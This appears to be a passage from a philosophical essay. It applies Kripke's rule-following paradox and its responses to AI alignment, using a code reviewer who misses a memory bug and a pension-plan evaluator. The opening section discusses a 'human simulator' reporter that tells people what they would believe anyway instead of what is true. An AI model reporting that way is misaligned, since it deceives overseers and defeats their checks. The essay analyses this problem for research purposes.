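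Suppose, for illustration, that the honest translator takes 10 bits for each of the predictor's concepts and the human simulator takes 100,000 bits in total. If the predictor has 1,000 concepts, the translator takes only 10,000 bits, and a penalty on complexity favours it. If the predictor has a million concepts, the translator takes 10 million bits, and the penalty favours the human simulator, which tells people what they would believe anyway. A penalty on slow reporters has a similar weakness, because finding the right part of a vast predictor may take more computation than imitating a fallible human.

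If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the predictor's concepts should stay close to human ones as it improves, which would keep the dictionary short. Christiano, Cotra and Xu couldn't assume this because they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, but a developer might reasonably bet on it. Experiments are needed to find out whether the concepts of trained systems do stay close to human ones.

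Naturalness helps even less with the pension plan. "Put benefit first" and "put fairness first" are equally short, and neither contains a disjunction. Simplicity counts against the rule "put benefit first in small budgets and fairness first in large ones", but it gives no reason to prefer either of the other two.

### What the reviewer values and how she errs

Even if a developer knew which button the reviewer would press for every possible patch, not just the 1,000 in her record, he couldn't work out what she values from that alone. Armstrong and Mindermann show this for any observer with complete knowledge of a person's behaviour. They split the person into a reward function, which measures how good each action is by her own standard, and a planner, which turns that standard into behaviour and includes all her biases and blind spots. An account of a person pairs a reward function with a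 planner, and it is compatible with her behaviour if the planner, given the reward function, produces exactly what she does. Any reward function can be made compatible with her behaviour by pairing it with a strange enough planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe four obstacles to the natural hope that the simplest account is the true one: three degenerate accounts and a reversed one. The reviewer's case can illustrate each of them. The last column concerns the long patch with the memory error.

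| Account | What she values | How she chooses | Her approval of the crashing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | code without flaws | tries to get it but overlooks some distant interactions | a mistake |
| Indifferent | nothing | presses the same buttons whatever she values | neither right nor wrong |
| Infallible | pressing exactly the buttons she presses | always takes the best option | correct |
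| Perverse | not pressing the buttons she presses | always takes the worst option | a failure, like all her other verdicts |
| Reversed | code with flaws | aims at the opposite of what she values, with her usual blind spots | a rare success |

The infallible account makes the appearance rule her standard. She approves whatever she would approve, and the error problem disappears because she never errs.

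These accounts are also short. Given any account of the reviewer, a simple program can work out which buttons she presses, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of those button presses. The indifferent, infallible and perverse accounts add only a line or two to that description. Suppose each adds 30 bits, while the reasonable account, which must also specify which of her verdicts are mistakes, adds 400. The prior then makes the infallible account 2^370 times as probable as the reasonable one.

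Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable account is longer, but they give several reasons to believe it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this bias is in her and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Philosophers have thought about rationality for thousands of years, but nobody has found a simple procedure for separating people's values from their errors. These reasons make the conjecture plausible, but there may be a short procedure that nobody has stated.

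The reversed account doesn't depend on the conjecture. It flips the signs of the reward and the planner, which takes only a few bits in any reasonable language, so it is about as simple as the reasonable account. Simplicity therefore cannot show whether the reviewer loves flawless code or hates it. She can tell the developer that she loves it, but speaking is also behaviour, and someone who acts against her values whenever she presses a button may do the same when she speaks.

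Lewis had reached a similar result in a different way. His interpretations assign a person degrees of belief and values, and an interpretation fits if the person's actions make sense given both. Suppose the company's program will run on machines that the reviewer will never hear about. On a sensible interpretation, she is 90 percent confident that it will work there. She values its working at 1 and its crashing at −1, so approval is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to her. On a perverse interpretation, she is 90 percent confident that it will crash, and she values crashing at 1 and working at −1, so approval is again worth 0.8. Since she will never see what happens on those machines, none of her actions will ever distinguish the two interpretations.

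Lewis excludes the second interpretation with principles of charity, by which we attribute to people the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived their life. Naturalness is only one part of charity. It explains why we take someone to want a long life rather than a long life unless he was born on a Monday. But "the program crashes" is as natural as "the program works", so another part of charity has to rule it out as what someone wants.

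Armstrong and Mindermann reach the same conclusion about machines. They think a learning system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observation can supply these, but they think a few modest assumptions might be enough for the system to learn the rest from data.

### What a model of her beliefs adds

Lang and Forré, who model an evaluator's approval as depending on what she believed she saw, make an assumption of this kind, and it lets them infer much of what she values. In one of their examples, slightly shortened here and given invented scores, an evaluator of computer code cares about four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She gives 2 to block A, which she believes is valid and has none of the other features, so validity has a weight of 2. She gives 3 to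 block B, which she believes is valid and simple, so simplicity has a weight of 1. She gives −1 to block C, which she believes is valid with one syntax error, so a syntax error has a weight of −3.

She has never believed that she was looking at a vulnerability, so her verdicts fit any weight for one, and an AI system could infer that she likes vulnerabilities. Then the developer shows her block D, which is valid and has a vulnerability that she notices, and she gives it −4. Since validity is worth 2, a vulnerability must have a weight of −6. If the developer knows that block A also contained a vulnerability, which she missed, he can calculate that A is worth 2 − 6 = −4 by her own standard, although she gave it 2.

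To do this, he had to assume that he knows which features she cares about, how far each is present in every block, and how far she believes it is. He also had to assume that her score adds up the weights of what she believes is there, so that all her errors are in her beliefs rather than in how she turns them into a score. This last assumption rules out the reversed reviewer, who likes vulnerabilities and scores against her own values, which simplicity couldn't do.

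The assumption also extends her verdicts. A vulnerability has the same weight in a patch of 50,000 lines as in a short block, because the developer listed "vulnerability" as a feature rather than "vulnerability in at most 500 lines", although her scores fit both. Lang and Forré acknowledge how much depends on the list. They point out that a single feature called "goodness" would always fit the evaluator's scores, but to use it the developer would need to know how good each output really is, which is what he is trying to find out.

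For uncheckable outputs, nobody has a list of which features are present. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a very capable AI model instead, on the hypothesis that human concepts are simple combinations of them. This is close to what we would expect if Wentworth's hypothesis were true. To imitate the evaluator's blind spots, they suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A version that is less capable in general might well have different blind spots from the evaluator's.

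Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs still wouldn't determine the pension plan's score. Suppose three small budgets had 1, 2 and 3 units of benefit and the same amounts of fairness, and she scored them 2, 4 and 6. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit these scores. If the plan has 5 units of benefit and −1 of fairness, it scores 10 if only benefit counts and −2 if only fairness does. She made no mistake about the budgets, so the model has no error to correct. A developer who gives each a weight of 1 because that looks simplest has decided for her how much fairness to the young counts.

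For code, the assumption that the reviewer's mistakes lie in her beliefs is clearly a good one, and her colleagues would make it without thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge one another's preferences and errors, and often agree. Since observation and simplicity don't force this agreement, they conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observing one another. On their view, a developer who calls the reviewer's approval of the long patch a mistake is relying on assumptions he shares with her colleagues, as well as on facts about her.

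## The answer from shared practice: no fact about the evaluator fixes the rule

The reviewer's colleagues call her approval of the long patch a mistake without first working out what fixes her standard. Perhaps their readiness to say so is enough, which is the idea behind Kripke's sceptical solution. The answers from dispositions, small steps, ideal conditions and naturalness are what he calls straight solutions, because each is an attempt to produce the fact the sceptic asked for. The sceptical solution does without such a fact, on the view that ordinary talk about meaning never needed one.

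### When people may say that someone means plus

A sentence such as "the cat is on the mat" seems to get its meaning from what would make it true (its truth condition), namely that a certain cat is on a certain mat. If "Jones means addition by 'plus'" also has a truth condition, some fact about Jones has to make it true, and the sceptic has argued that there is no such fact. So Kripke asks instead when people may assert this sentence and how asserting it then is useful to them.

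Jones's neighbours may say that he means addition if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if his wrong answers aren't bizarre. If he says 68 + 57 is 115, they can see that he forgot to carry, but if he says 5, they can't see what he did as adding at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Kripke's example of why such assertions are useful. A customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer counts aloud to five, handing over an apple at each number. The customer gets what he wants because they both count the same way, and it helps to know in advance which grocers do. Kripke treats people's agreement in these responses as a brute fact about human life.

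This describes ordinary practice well. A teacher decides that a pupil can add by marking the pupil's exercises, without looking inside his head. The account also allows for mistakes, which the dispositional answer could not easily do. The neighbours of the man who always forgets to carry get different answers from his, so they may call him wrong however firm his disposition is. Kripke contrasts him with a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone since birth. If Crusoe feels sure that "green" applies to a blue stone, nobody is there to disagree, and whatever seems right to him is right. Kripke concludes that the idea of following a rule has no content for a person considered in isolation.

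On this account, the reviewer's colleagues are entitled to say that she follows the merit rule, since her verdicts on short patches match theirs and she accepts correction when she makes a mistake. They don't need a fact about her that rules out every rival rule.

### Whether a community does better than one person

Blackburn doubts that bringing in more people helps. All the people who have ever lived have added only finitely many pairs of numbers, and they were disposed to add only finitely many more. A version of quus with a high enough cutoff therefore fits the whole community as well as it fits Jones. The community also has Crusoe's other problem, because whatever seems right to the community is right.

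Kripke can reply that he never offered the community's dispositions as the fact that makes Jones mean addition. This is a fair defence against the point about finite dispositions. That point does more damage to a theory like Horwich's, on which a person means by a word whatever it means in her community. But Blackburn also argues that one person can use anything a community can use to escape the sceptic. Crusoe can compare his present use of "green" with marks he made last year and decide that one of them was a mistake. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker similarly argue that a practice requires many occasions but not many people.

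Boghossian objects that the conditions for saying that someone means addition need not mention a community. The reviewer could reread her verdicts from last spring, find that all but one fit "approve if there is no flaw", and conclude that this was her rule and the exception was a slip. Warren Goldfarb objects instead that Kripke's conditions only describe when people actually say that someone means addition. If so, the account fails the normativity condition, although Kripke could answer that when he gave up the demand for a fact about what Jones means, he also gave up the demand for a fact that determines what Jones should do.

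### Denying facts about meaning

If no fact makes "Jones means addition" true, the sentence might be false, or it might have some purpose other than stating a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Boghossian, Anandi Hattiangadi and others think both options are self-defeating.

Suppose all such sentences are false but useful. J. L. Mackie held a similar view of morality, that moral judgements are false but accepting some of them helps people cooperate. A philosopher who treats "Jones means addition" the same way could advise people to go on saying it whenever Jones's answers agree with theirs. But this advice is a rule, and on this view nobody ever follows a rule, so the philosopher can't explain what good it does people to follow the advice.

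Suppose instead that the sentence works like "Let's write a fugue!", which expresses a plan rather than describing anything. Even a sentence like this has correct and incorrect uses. Glenn uses it correctly if he plans to write a fugue. The sceptic proposes another condition, on which Glenn must plan to write a fugue if he speaks before a certain date, and a novel if he speaks from that date on. If the date is late enough, everything Glenn ever says fits both conditions. Only a fact about Glenn or his community could exclude the sceptic's condition, and the sceptical solution can't appeal to such facts. The same problem arises for approval. Even if "she meant the merit rule" is really a way of urging developers to treat the crashing patch as a failure, something must still make it urge that and not something else.

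Hattiangadi raises the objection against Allan Gibbard, who explains moral claims by the states of mind they express and treats claims about meaning in the same way. She argues that this method, as used in ethics, takes for granted that states of mind have contents, which is what a theory of meaning has to explain.

Gibbard replies by comparing meaning with ethics. If being good consists in being pleasurable, then goodness can be explained by a natural property. But the claim that it consists in this is itself ethical, and if A. J. Ayer was right about ethics, it amounts to "Hurrah for all and only what's pleasurable." In the same way, meaning addition might consist in some natural property of speakers, even though the claim that it does is normative, not scientific.

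The reply shows that Gibbard can accept an explanation of meaning in one sense while denying it in another. It is less clear that this ends the dispute, because the sceptic can ask what makes the hurrah a hurrah for pleasure and not for pleasure before 2050. Gibbard also needs a natural property for meaning to consist in, and the candidates include dispositions, which had their own difficulties. Incoherence seems to me a serious charge against the full sceptical solution, but a developer can keep the emphasis on shared practice without denying that there are facts about meaning.

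### Standards that settle over time

McDowell thinks Kripke conceded too much. A person trained to use signposts goes the way the sign points without first interpreting it, and her training has brought her into a custom. McDowell thinks we can say that there are facts about what signs mean within a custom.

George Wilson, by contrast, thinks the sceptic refutes only the picture of meaning in which a speaker first picks out a property or function without the help of language, then attaches a word to it and so fixes every later use. In his view nobody can do this, but there are still facts about meaning, because what people mean by an expression is "something that gets settled only over the course of time".

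This fits the sixty-year pension plan. Perhaps it is not yet settled whether "a good plan" puts benefit or fairness first, and the evaluator will settle it only by deciding real cases.

The view suits the long patch less well. If engineers spent twenty years approving programs with memory errors that none of them could find, it would be strange to say that they had settled on a sense of "flaw" that excludes such errors. Michael Kremer has objected that Wilson's view is liable to collapse into subjectivism, and Alexander Miller has objected that it faces the same sceptical challenge it was meant to avoid. Miller's objection has some force, because any number of later decisions will also fit more than one rule. Verheggen thinks Wilson's target is too narrow. In her view, the paradox comes from any theory in which things considered apart from our descriptions of them set the standard for our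 words, whether those things are abstract properties or ordinary features of the world.

### How hunting and teaching could produce rules

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) gives practice a central role but still holds that people can get a rule wrong together. He imagines creatures much like us who don't yet follow rules and asks which of their ordinary activities would lead them to start.

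Pettit's creatures begin with a sensitivity that many animals have. A pigeon can learn to peck at triangular doors of any colour, but it never thinks about triangularity, so it can't try to get triangles right. The creatures also hunt together. To propose a hunt, one of them has to think of a kind of animal and expect the others to recognise the same kind, and it helps to have a name for it, such as "tigroo". But if two of them disagree about whether the animal in the bushes is a tigroo, they may give up and go home. Nothing yet makes either one wrong, because each uses the word as his own sensitivity prompts him.

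Teaching changes this, because a teacher and a learner have to assume that there is one pattern for both of them to track. When they disagree, they must therefore suppose that something is hindering one of them, such as bad light, distance or faulty eyesight. A natural way to find out which one would be to ask other people and go with the majority. Pettit insists that they defer because the majority's view helps them track the pattern, not just to get along. How much it helps depends on the case. If the question is whether a telephone booth counts as a box, usage decides, so the majority is bound to be right. If the question is what colour a stone is, the majority's view is good evidence but could be wrong. It is good evidence because one person is more likely to be colour-blind than to be the only one who sees the colour properly.

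A whole generation can therefore be mistaken. Pettit mentions a recent suggestion that people have become more sensitive to violet and once missed the colour, which would explain why painters hardly used it before the 1860s. He contrasts his account with Kripke's, on which calling someone a rule-follower does little more than approve of his conformity with the group.

For the long patch, this gives the verdict most people would want. Engineers teach one another to recognise flaws, on the assumption that there is something to recognise, and the length of a 50,000-line patch hinders all of them in doing so. Their agreement that the patch is fine would be weak evidence that it is, and could not make it fine. Where disagreement persists, Pettit allows people to set the case aside, go on thinking that the others are hindered in some unknown way, or conclude that the property has no definite application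 there, as in borderline cases of baldness. The last response seems appropriate for the pension plan.

Pettit's account explains how creatures might come to follow rules more convincingly than it explains what makes the rule addition and not quus. His creatures anticipate new cases from dispositions that they correct in light of one another's responses, but the corrected dispositions are still finite. (Miller has also suggested that an earlier version of the account presupposed rule-following, and Pettit wrote the new one partly in answer.) Pettit defines a hindrance as whatever best explains why people diverge. If nobody can see the flaw in a program, nobody diverges, and the practice gives the engineers no reason to look for a hindrance until the program crashes.

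### Proposals for AI that build on practice

One proposal applies these ideas to AI systems, following Wittgenstein's remark that obeying a rule is a practice. On this view, no list of exceptions will make a command unambiguous, and people understand one another's commands because they share psychological traits, social groups and a culture. Developers should therefore let a system observe people carrying out commands in many settings, and give it information about who those people are. Trainers could also tell the system whether it has carried out a command satisfactorily, without explaining why, since it could misread the explanation too. Or developers could build different systems for people with different backgrounds.

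These recommendations would help with ordinary commands, whose results people can see. But if the trainers can't check a patch, calling it "satisfactory" just adds another verdict of the kind the reviewer gave. The proposal's defenders concede that it doesn't settle new situations. Suppose a chess player with one minute to move knocks over some pieces and spends time putting them back. The rules may not determine whether that time counts, and past games don't either if this has never happened before.

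Courts routinely face such gaps. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares an AI system extending its training data with a judge extending precedent, the past decisions that bind her. Sometimes several extrapolations fit the precedents equally well. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a court must then weigh the competing interests for itself. Ronald Dworkin held that the judge's decision has to fit the precedents but should also draw on general moral principles. Cass Sunstein preferred reasoning from one case to a similar one, because people can often agree on a result without agreeing on a theory behind it. He later accepted that analogies are not enough, since something has to determine which similarities matter. The reviewer's record raises the same difficulty, because the long patch looks clean, like the patches she approved, but has a flaw, like the ones she rejected.

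Caputo recommends that AI systems draft rules with examples of how they apply, and that people respond to both. This is meant to teach a system which features of a case matter, as well as how similar cases came out. A panel that had approved "put benefit first" might withdraw its approval after seeing an example in which the rule halves the pensions of people now aged twenty. If people can understand them, such examples would show where rival rules give different results before a system acts on either.

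Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that a system should satisfy anybody's preferences as such. Preferences change over time and with context, and people construct them from reasons and values. The paper proposes that each system should instead meet standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. It also argues that current training treats a judgement about whether an output meets a particular norm as an overall preference for it. A persuasive summary might well affect the reviewer's answer to "Which patch do you prefer?" more than her answer to "Does this use freed memory?"

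An agreed standard can exclude rules that her verdicts could not. The engineers could write that no patch may use freed memory, whatever its length and whether or not a reviewer would notice. If we grant that they understand their own words, this excludes both the length rule and the appearance rule. But people can't determine from the standard alone whether a particular patch meets it.

### What agreement amounts to when nobody can check

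Suppose 21 engineers read the long patch, and each has a 10 percent chance, independently of the others, of connecting lines 212 and 41,007. If they vote, the chance that a majority rejects the patch is about one in 740,000. But the chance that at least one of them notices the flaw is 89 percent, and if she shows the two lines to the others, they will probably all reject it. A practice in which people correct one another is therefore far more likely to catch the flaw than one that counts their inclinations.

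If no engineer can find the flaw, adding more engineers doesn't help. They can still agree on a verdict, but only because they all miss the same thing. They can also agree on a procedure, such as approving any program that passes ten thousand tests. They would then be following a shared rule, but a program they approve could still crash.

The engineers also agree on what would show that they were wrong. All of them would accept a crash, or the two lines side by side, as proof of a flaw. This agreement covers patches that nobody has read, and it is a good reason to say that the merit rule is theirs. On Kripke's account, they can say after a crash that the flaw had been there all along. It is harder to explain on that account why this is true, since nothing in their practice entitled anyone to say so before the crash.

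People have no comparable agreement about the pension plan. If pensions run out in 2060, some will call the plan a failure and others will say it was worth it for the sake of the generation it helped.

### Decisions that make law and decisions that do not

Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Suppose the council wrote it before anyone had an electric scooter. Its members knew nothing about scooters and had never had to decide how much quiet they would give up for convenient travel. If a court now rules that scooters are vehicles, then for the purposes of that rule they are, and later courts will treat the ruling as precedent. On Hart's view the ruling might be unwise, but it can't misreport what the rule already required, because the rule left the question open. (Dworkin would say that there was a better answer for the court to find.)

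When a board of engineers approves a program that none of them has read, its decision also has effects. The company may release the program, and nobody will be disciplined for it. But if line 41,007 uses memory that line 212 has already freed, the approval doesn't fix the bug. Similarly, if a judge bans scooters because she believes that they weigh 500 kilograms, her ruling may bind people, but it doesn't change the scooters' weight.

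The pension plan raises both kinds of question. Whether contributions will cover payments in 2060 is like the question of whether the program works, and no parliament can settle it by voting. How much the old may gain at the expense of the young is more like the question about scooters. With the invented scores used earlier, the evaluator's verdicts on small budgets show only that the weights of benefit and fairness add up to 2. The plan scores 5 on benefit and −1 on fairness, so its total is positive whenever the weight of benefit is above one third. If she chooses 0.5 for benefit and 1.5 for fairness, the total is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. In this simple model somebody still has to choose one number, and the evaluator would do well to choose it before she reads the AI system's summary.

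### Who would choose

If people choose this number instead of discovering it, having the evaluator judge more small budgets of the old kind won't reveal it. A developer can't claim that the system misread her, or that it learned what she values about such trade-offs. A system trained on her verdicts will still score the plan, so if nobody chooses the number deliberately, training will set it by accident.

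The companies now have most of this power. Caputo points out that they write the policies on which they train their systems. When he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had both experimented with public deliberation, but neither had fully built the results into its models. A company that chooses the weight decides how to treat pensioners who never hired it. The evaluator's verdicts on small budgets did not authorize the company to do this, and the evaluator has no obvious authority over the pensioners either.

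Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend negotiation among everyone affected, which is fairer but harder to arrange. The engineers and their customers could meet to negotiate over the patch. But many of the people who will live under the pension plan are not yet born, so somebody would have to speak for them, and the others would have to agree on who.

A body that works like a court could rule on the plans one by one and give reasons that guide later decisions. But courts mostly wait for someone to complain, and a person harmed by an output that nobody can check may never find out. Such a body would have to choose outputs to examine on its own initiative. It would also need a way to reverse a bad ruling before a system had applied it thousands of times.

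The panel's members would probably give reasons for the weight they want on fairness, rather than treat it as a matter of taste. Those who wanted a higher weight would say that the young had no part in the decision, and those who wanted a lower one would say that the old are poorer. Each side would expect the other to recognise these as reasons, and would think that a panel which ignored them had chosen badly, even if all its members agreed.

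## The answer from norms: what ought to be approved

When a member of the pension panel complains that her colleagues ignored the young, she means that they approved a plan they ought to have rejected, not that they broke with their past verdicts or acted out of character. Defenders of the answer from norms start from complaints like hers. They argue that a rule is a standard for what people should do, so no description of what evaluators have done, or would do with more sleep or more knowledge, can determine what the rule is.

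In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg (2011) illustrates this point with salt. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, but it won't dissolve in water already saturated with salt. Nobody thinks the salt has made a mistake; it has only failed to show its disposition. In the same way, a theory of ideal conditions may describe how the reviewer would respond if nothing interfered, without explaining why she ought to respond that way.

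### Whether meaning carries obligations

Kripke wrote as if meaning something by a word put a speaker under an obligation. Boghossian at first agreed, and Daniel Whiting still does. They start from the claim, accepted by everyone in the debate, that if "green" means green, the word applies correctly only to green things. They infer that someone who means green by "green" ought not to apply it to anything else.

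Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that this follows. Suppose a witness tells the police that a red car was green, to protect a friend. He has probably done wrong, but the wrong is lying. If the lie would save an innocent person's life, many people would say that he ought to tell it. He means the same by "green" in both cases. So it takes some moral or practical principle to get from "this sentence is false" to "he ought not to say it", and that principle doesn't come from the meaning of "green".

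Whiting replies that other considerations can override the obligation. On his view, the witness who lies to save a life breaks a rule of language for a better reason, much as people break promises in emergencies. This reply works for the witness, but it is less convincing for a man alone in his kitchen who calls his red cup green because it amuses him, since it is hard to say what he has violated.

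Boghossian later doubted the inference himself, and he asked what would make a word like "correct" genuinely normative. The critics tend to assume that a normative claim must entail what a person should do given what she believes. But the correct verdict can differ from the one she should give on her beliefs. The reviewer of the long patch has read it and believes it has no flaw, so given her beliefs she should approve it. "No flaw" is still incorrect, because the patch contains the memory error.

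Verheggen (2011), in *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*, distinguishes the trivial claim that words have conditions of correct use from two stronger claims, that norms determine those conditions and that statements about those conditions have implications for what people should do. She takes a middle position. In her view, what speakers ought to say depends on what they want, such as to tell the truth, but every fact about meaning has such conditional implications, whereas a natural fact has them only by accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, Allan Gibbard treats only the concept of meaning as normative and allows that meaning itself may consist in a natural property.

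The critics seem to have the stronger argument about obligation, but a developer can accept either result. He needs only conditions of correct use to say that the reviewer's approval was a mistake. The meaning of a word can't by itself settle which patches the company should release. For example, if a hospital's computers are down and the flawed patch would get them running, perhaps the reviewer ought to approve it.

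The debate also matters less than it seems to, because even if Whiting is right, he has only given a test for other people's answers to the sceptic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* distinguishes the view that certain norms are in force because words have meanings from the view that words have meanings because certain norms are in force. Kripke's condition concerns norms that are in force because words have meanings. If the reviewer ought to reject the patch because she meant the merit rule, this "ought" can't also be what makes it true that she meant the merit rule. To answer the sceptic himself, Whiting would need a norm that explains why words have their meanings, or a good reason to stop looking for any such explanation.

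### Meaning as a fact that needs no explanation

Barry Stroud and John McDowell think there is a good reason to stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stroud holds that nobody can explain meaning "from outside", without describing people as meaning and understanding things. Kripke's sceptic demands a fact that would instruct someone how to use her words. But she would have to understand the instruction, so no fact could give her a language in the first place. McDowell traces the sceptic's problem to the assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can fit some actions and not others. Without that assumption, we can say that the speaker meant addition and that nothing more basic makes this true.

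Boghossian is sympathetic to this view of thoughts but finds it implausible for words. A mark on paper could have meant anything, so it is natural to suppose that people give it its meaning. It is harder to suppose that people give the thought that 68 and 57 make 125 its meaning.

Kripke dismissed this kind of reply as desperate. Colin McGinn answered that Kripke had assumed that talk of meaning must reduce to talk of something else, and that Kripke had accepted unreduced meaning in his earlier work. Boghossian thinks that Kripke needed an argument like J. L. Mackie's, that moral properties would be too strange to believe in, but never gave one.

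These are fair replies. Physicists don't explain electric charge by anything more basic, but they can say what it does, and a defender of basic meanings should be able to do the same for meaning. Ginsborg thinks this is the view's weak point. Someone who means addition says 125, then 126 for the next sum, and so on, as reliably as if she had a disposition to add. If meaning addition isn't a disposition, this reliability needs explaining. Verheggen shows that the view can at least be informative. Developing an idea of Donald Davidson's, she argues that nobody could have a language without having interacted with another person and with things in a world they share, because only this could make someone aware that she might be mistaken.

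Boghossian draws a more troubling conclusion from the finitude problem. He argues that if meanings are determinate, facts that don't involve meaning fail to fix them. Then two reviewers could in principle be alike in every verdict, disposition and brain cell, although one meant the merit rule and the other the length rule. Philosophers can treat meaning as basic without accepting this conclusion. Most developers would probably want them to avoid it, because if it were true, no measurement could distinguish the two reviewers.

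If meaning is basic, a developer may say that the reviewer meant "flaw" in the ordinary sense without explaining it further, which is roughly what he was doing anyway. This doesn't help him with the pension plan, because the evaluator may never have meant anything definite about benefit and fairness, in which case there is no basic fact to appeal to.

### How a rule leads to an action

Even if the reviewer accepted a definite rule, she still has to apply it to a particular patch to reach a verdict. Boghossian and Wright both argue that this step raises a puzzle that solving Kripke's would not remove.

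Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, sets out Boghossian's version with a rule about e-mail. A woman intends to answer every e-mail as soon as she receives it. When she notices a new one, she has to infer from her intention and this observation that she should answer it now. But Boghossian holds that to infer is to follow a rule, roughly "from 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'". To apply that rule, she has to recognise that her intention and observation have the right form, and then infer that she should draw the conclusion. This second inference needs a rule too, and applying it takes a third inference. If following a rule always requires an inference, and every inference requires following a rule, nobody can begin to follow one.

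In Wright's version, a person follows a rule only if she can recognise the circumstances it mentions without using the rule itself. The woman can recognise an e-mail without thinking about her policy of answering. But to see that the rule "call a thing red if it is red" applies, she must already judge the thing to be red, so she needs the concept before she can learn the word. Wright thinks that Wittgenstein discredited the idea that such thoughts come before language, and concludes that in the most basic cases nothing really guides us.

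People do answer their e-mail, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Boghossian looks for a way to describe accepting a rule without a state that has content, such as an intention, but finds none, because a mere disposition wouldn't make the woman's reply reasonable from her own point of view. The only solution he sees is to treat following a rule as basic and give up the idea that it requires inference. Alexander Miller also gives up that idea. He thinks someone trained in a custom of following such rules moves straight from the intention and the observation to the action. Reiland objects that this makes the step look merely causal, whereas the woman takes her intention and the new e-mail to support answering it. He would rather deny that people follow a rule each time they infer something, since that picture of ordinary inference seems too intellectual. This probably requires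 giving up the least, because it leaves the woman's reasoning as it appears to her.

All of these proposals imply that people apply at least one rule without consulting another. The reviewer does this when she sees lines 212 and 41,007 together and calls them a flaw. But when she reviews the whole long patch, she never notices the flaw, so the rule "If there is a flaw, reject it" can't guide her to reject the patch, however well she understands the rule.

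Reiland's closing suggestion helps here, because it separates being guided by a rule from being subject to one. A person who speaks a public language does something that makes her subject to its rules, even if she is mistaken about what they are. A driver who speeds because he missed a road sign is still breaking the speed limit. In the same way, the merit rule could make the reviewer's approval wrong even when it could not guide her. But the rules of a public language also need an explanation, and shared practice is the natural place to look for one.

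### Responses that fit

Ginsborg looks for a norm that comes before meaning. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos only by copying other people. The child recites the even numbers up to 40 and goes on to 42. When someone asks whether she should have said 43, the child can't answer that she was adding two, because she has never thought of the series that way. But she is surprised, and she insists that 42 comes next.

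A trainer can also teach a parrot to say "green" when it sees green things. Ginsborg thinks the parrot's behaviour and the child's have the same kind of natural explanation. Both are trained on examples and are built to go on from them in a certain way. But the child also takes her response to be appropriate to what came before. Ginsborg calls this normativity primitive because it doesn't depend on any rule the child has already grasped.

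Kripke assumed that the speaker could know she ought to say 125 only by knowing what she had meant by "plus". Ginsborg instead explains meaning in terms of what is appropriate to say. On her account, 125 is the appropriate answer given the sums the speaker has done, whatever the speaker meant by them and even if she meant nothing. To mean addition is to be disposed to give the sum and, in giving it, to take each answer to be appropriate in this way. If the speaker forgets to carry and says 115, she has made a mistake, because 115 isn't what she is disposed to regard as appropriate.

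One objection is that people's sense of what fits might differ. Wittgenstein's pupil would be as confident in 1004 as his teacher is in 1002. Ginsborg answers that the mere possibility of someone who lacks our conviction doesn't undermine it. She also considers unusual continuations that follow a real mathematical rule. When she wrote, an online encyclopedia listed 637 sequences containing the segment 2, 4, 6, 8. One lists the nearest neighbours of the Mersenne primes (primes one less than a power of 2, such as 3, 7, 31 and 127), so it continues 30, 32, 126, 128. Ginsborg says a child who went on like this might be a genius, but would owe us an explanation that a child who said 10 would not.

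Another objection, which Reiland attributes to both Adrian Haddock and Ben Sorgiovanni, reuses the sceptic's original method. Perhaps the child takes 42 to be "quorrect", where a response is quorrect if it is correct before some date and not correct after it. Ginsborg replies that the concept of appropriateness is a special case. People learn "green" by going on from examples of its use, but they don't seem to acquire their sense of appropriateness that way. The child also never gave herself the rule "go on appropriately", so it doesn't matter what she might have meant by it. Reiland thinks this reply needs more support and suggests that the concept is innate and has an evolutionary history. That seems right, because without some such account Ginsborg exempts one basic attitude from the sceptic's questions, and a critic will ask why "plus" can't be exempt too.

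Whether the reviewer's approval is correct depends on whose sense of fit counts. She would approve the long patch and consider that appropriate, so if her own dispositions decide, her approval is correct and the error problem returns. Ginsborg assumes in this article that other philosophers can solve that problem, but she also allows that what is appropriate can differ from what someone is disposed to find appropriate. A speaker who meant quus without realising it would confidently say 5, yet 125 would still be the answer that fitted her earlier sums. Similarly, anyone who knew about lines 212 and 41,007 would find that rejection fits the reviewer's record and approval doesn't. This supports the merit rule without relying on what the reviewer meant.

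For the pension plan, people who know all the details would still disagree. Some would feel that putting benefit first carries on from the small budgets, and others would feel that putting fairness first does. Ginsborg took her idea from Immanuel Kant's account of beauty, in which someone who finds a painting beautiful thinks that everyone ought to respond as she does, though she has no criterion to show them. Evaluators often judge prose or translations in this way, and they may well agree. When they disagree, each can appeal only to their own sense of being right.

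### Approval as evidence of value

A more ambitious defender of norms drops the evaluator's point of view and holds that an output deserves approval because of reasons that don't depend on what she thinks. The long patch deserves rejection because it will crash and people will lose their work. These would be reasons against releasing it even if there were no reviewer. The reviewer's verdicts are evidence of these reasons.

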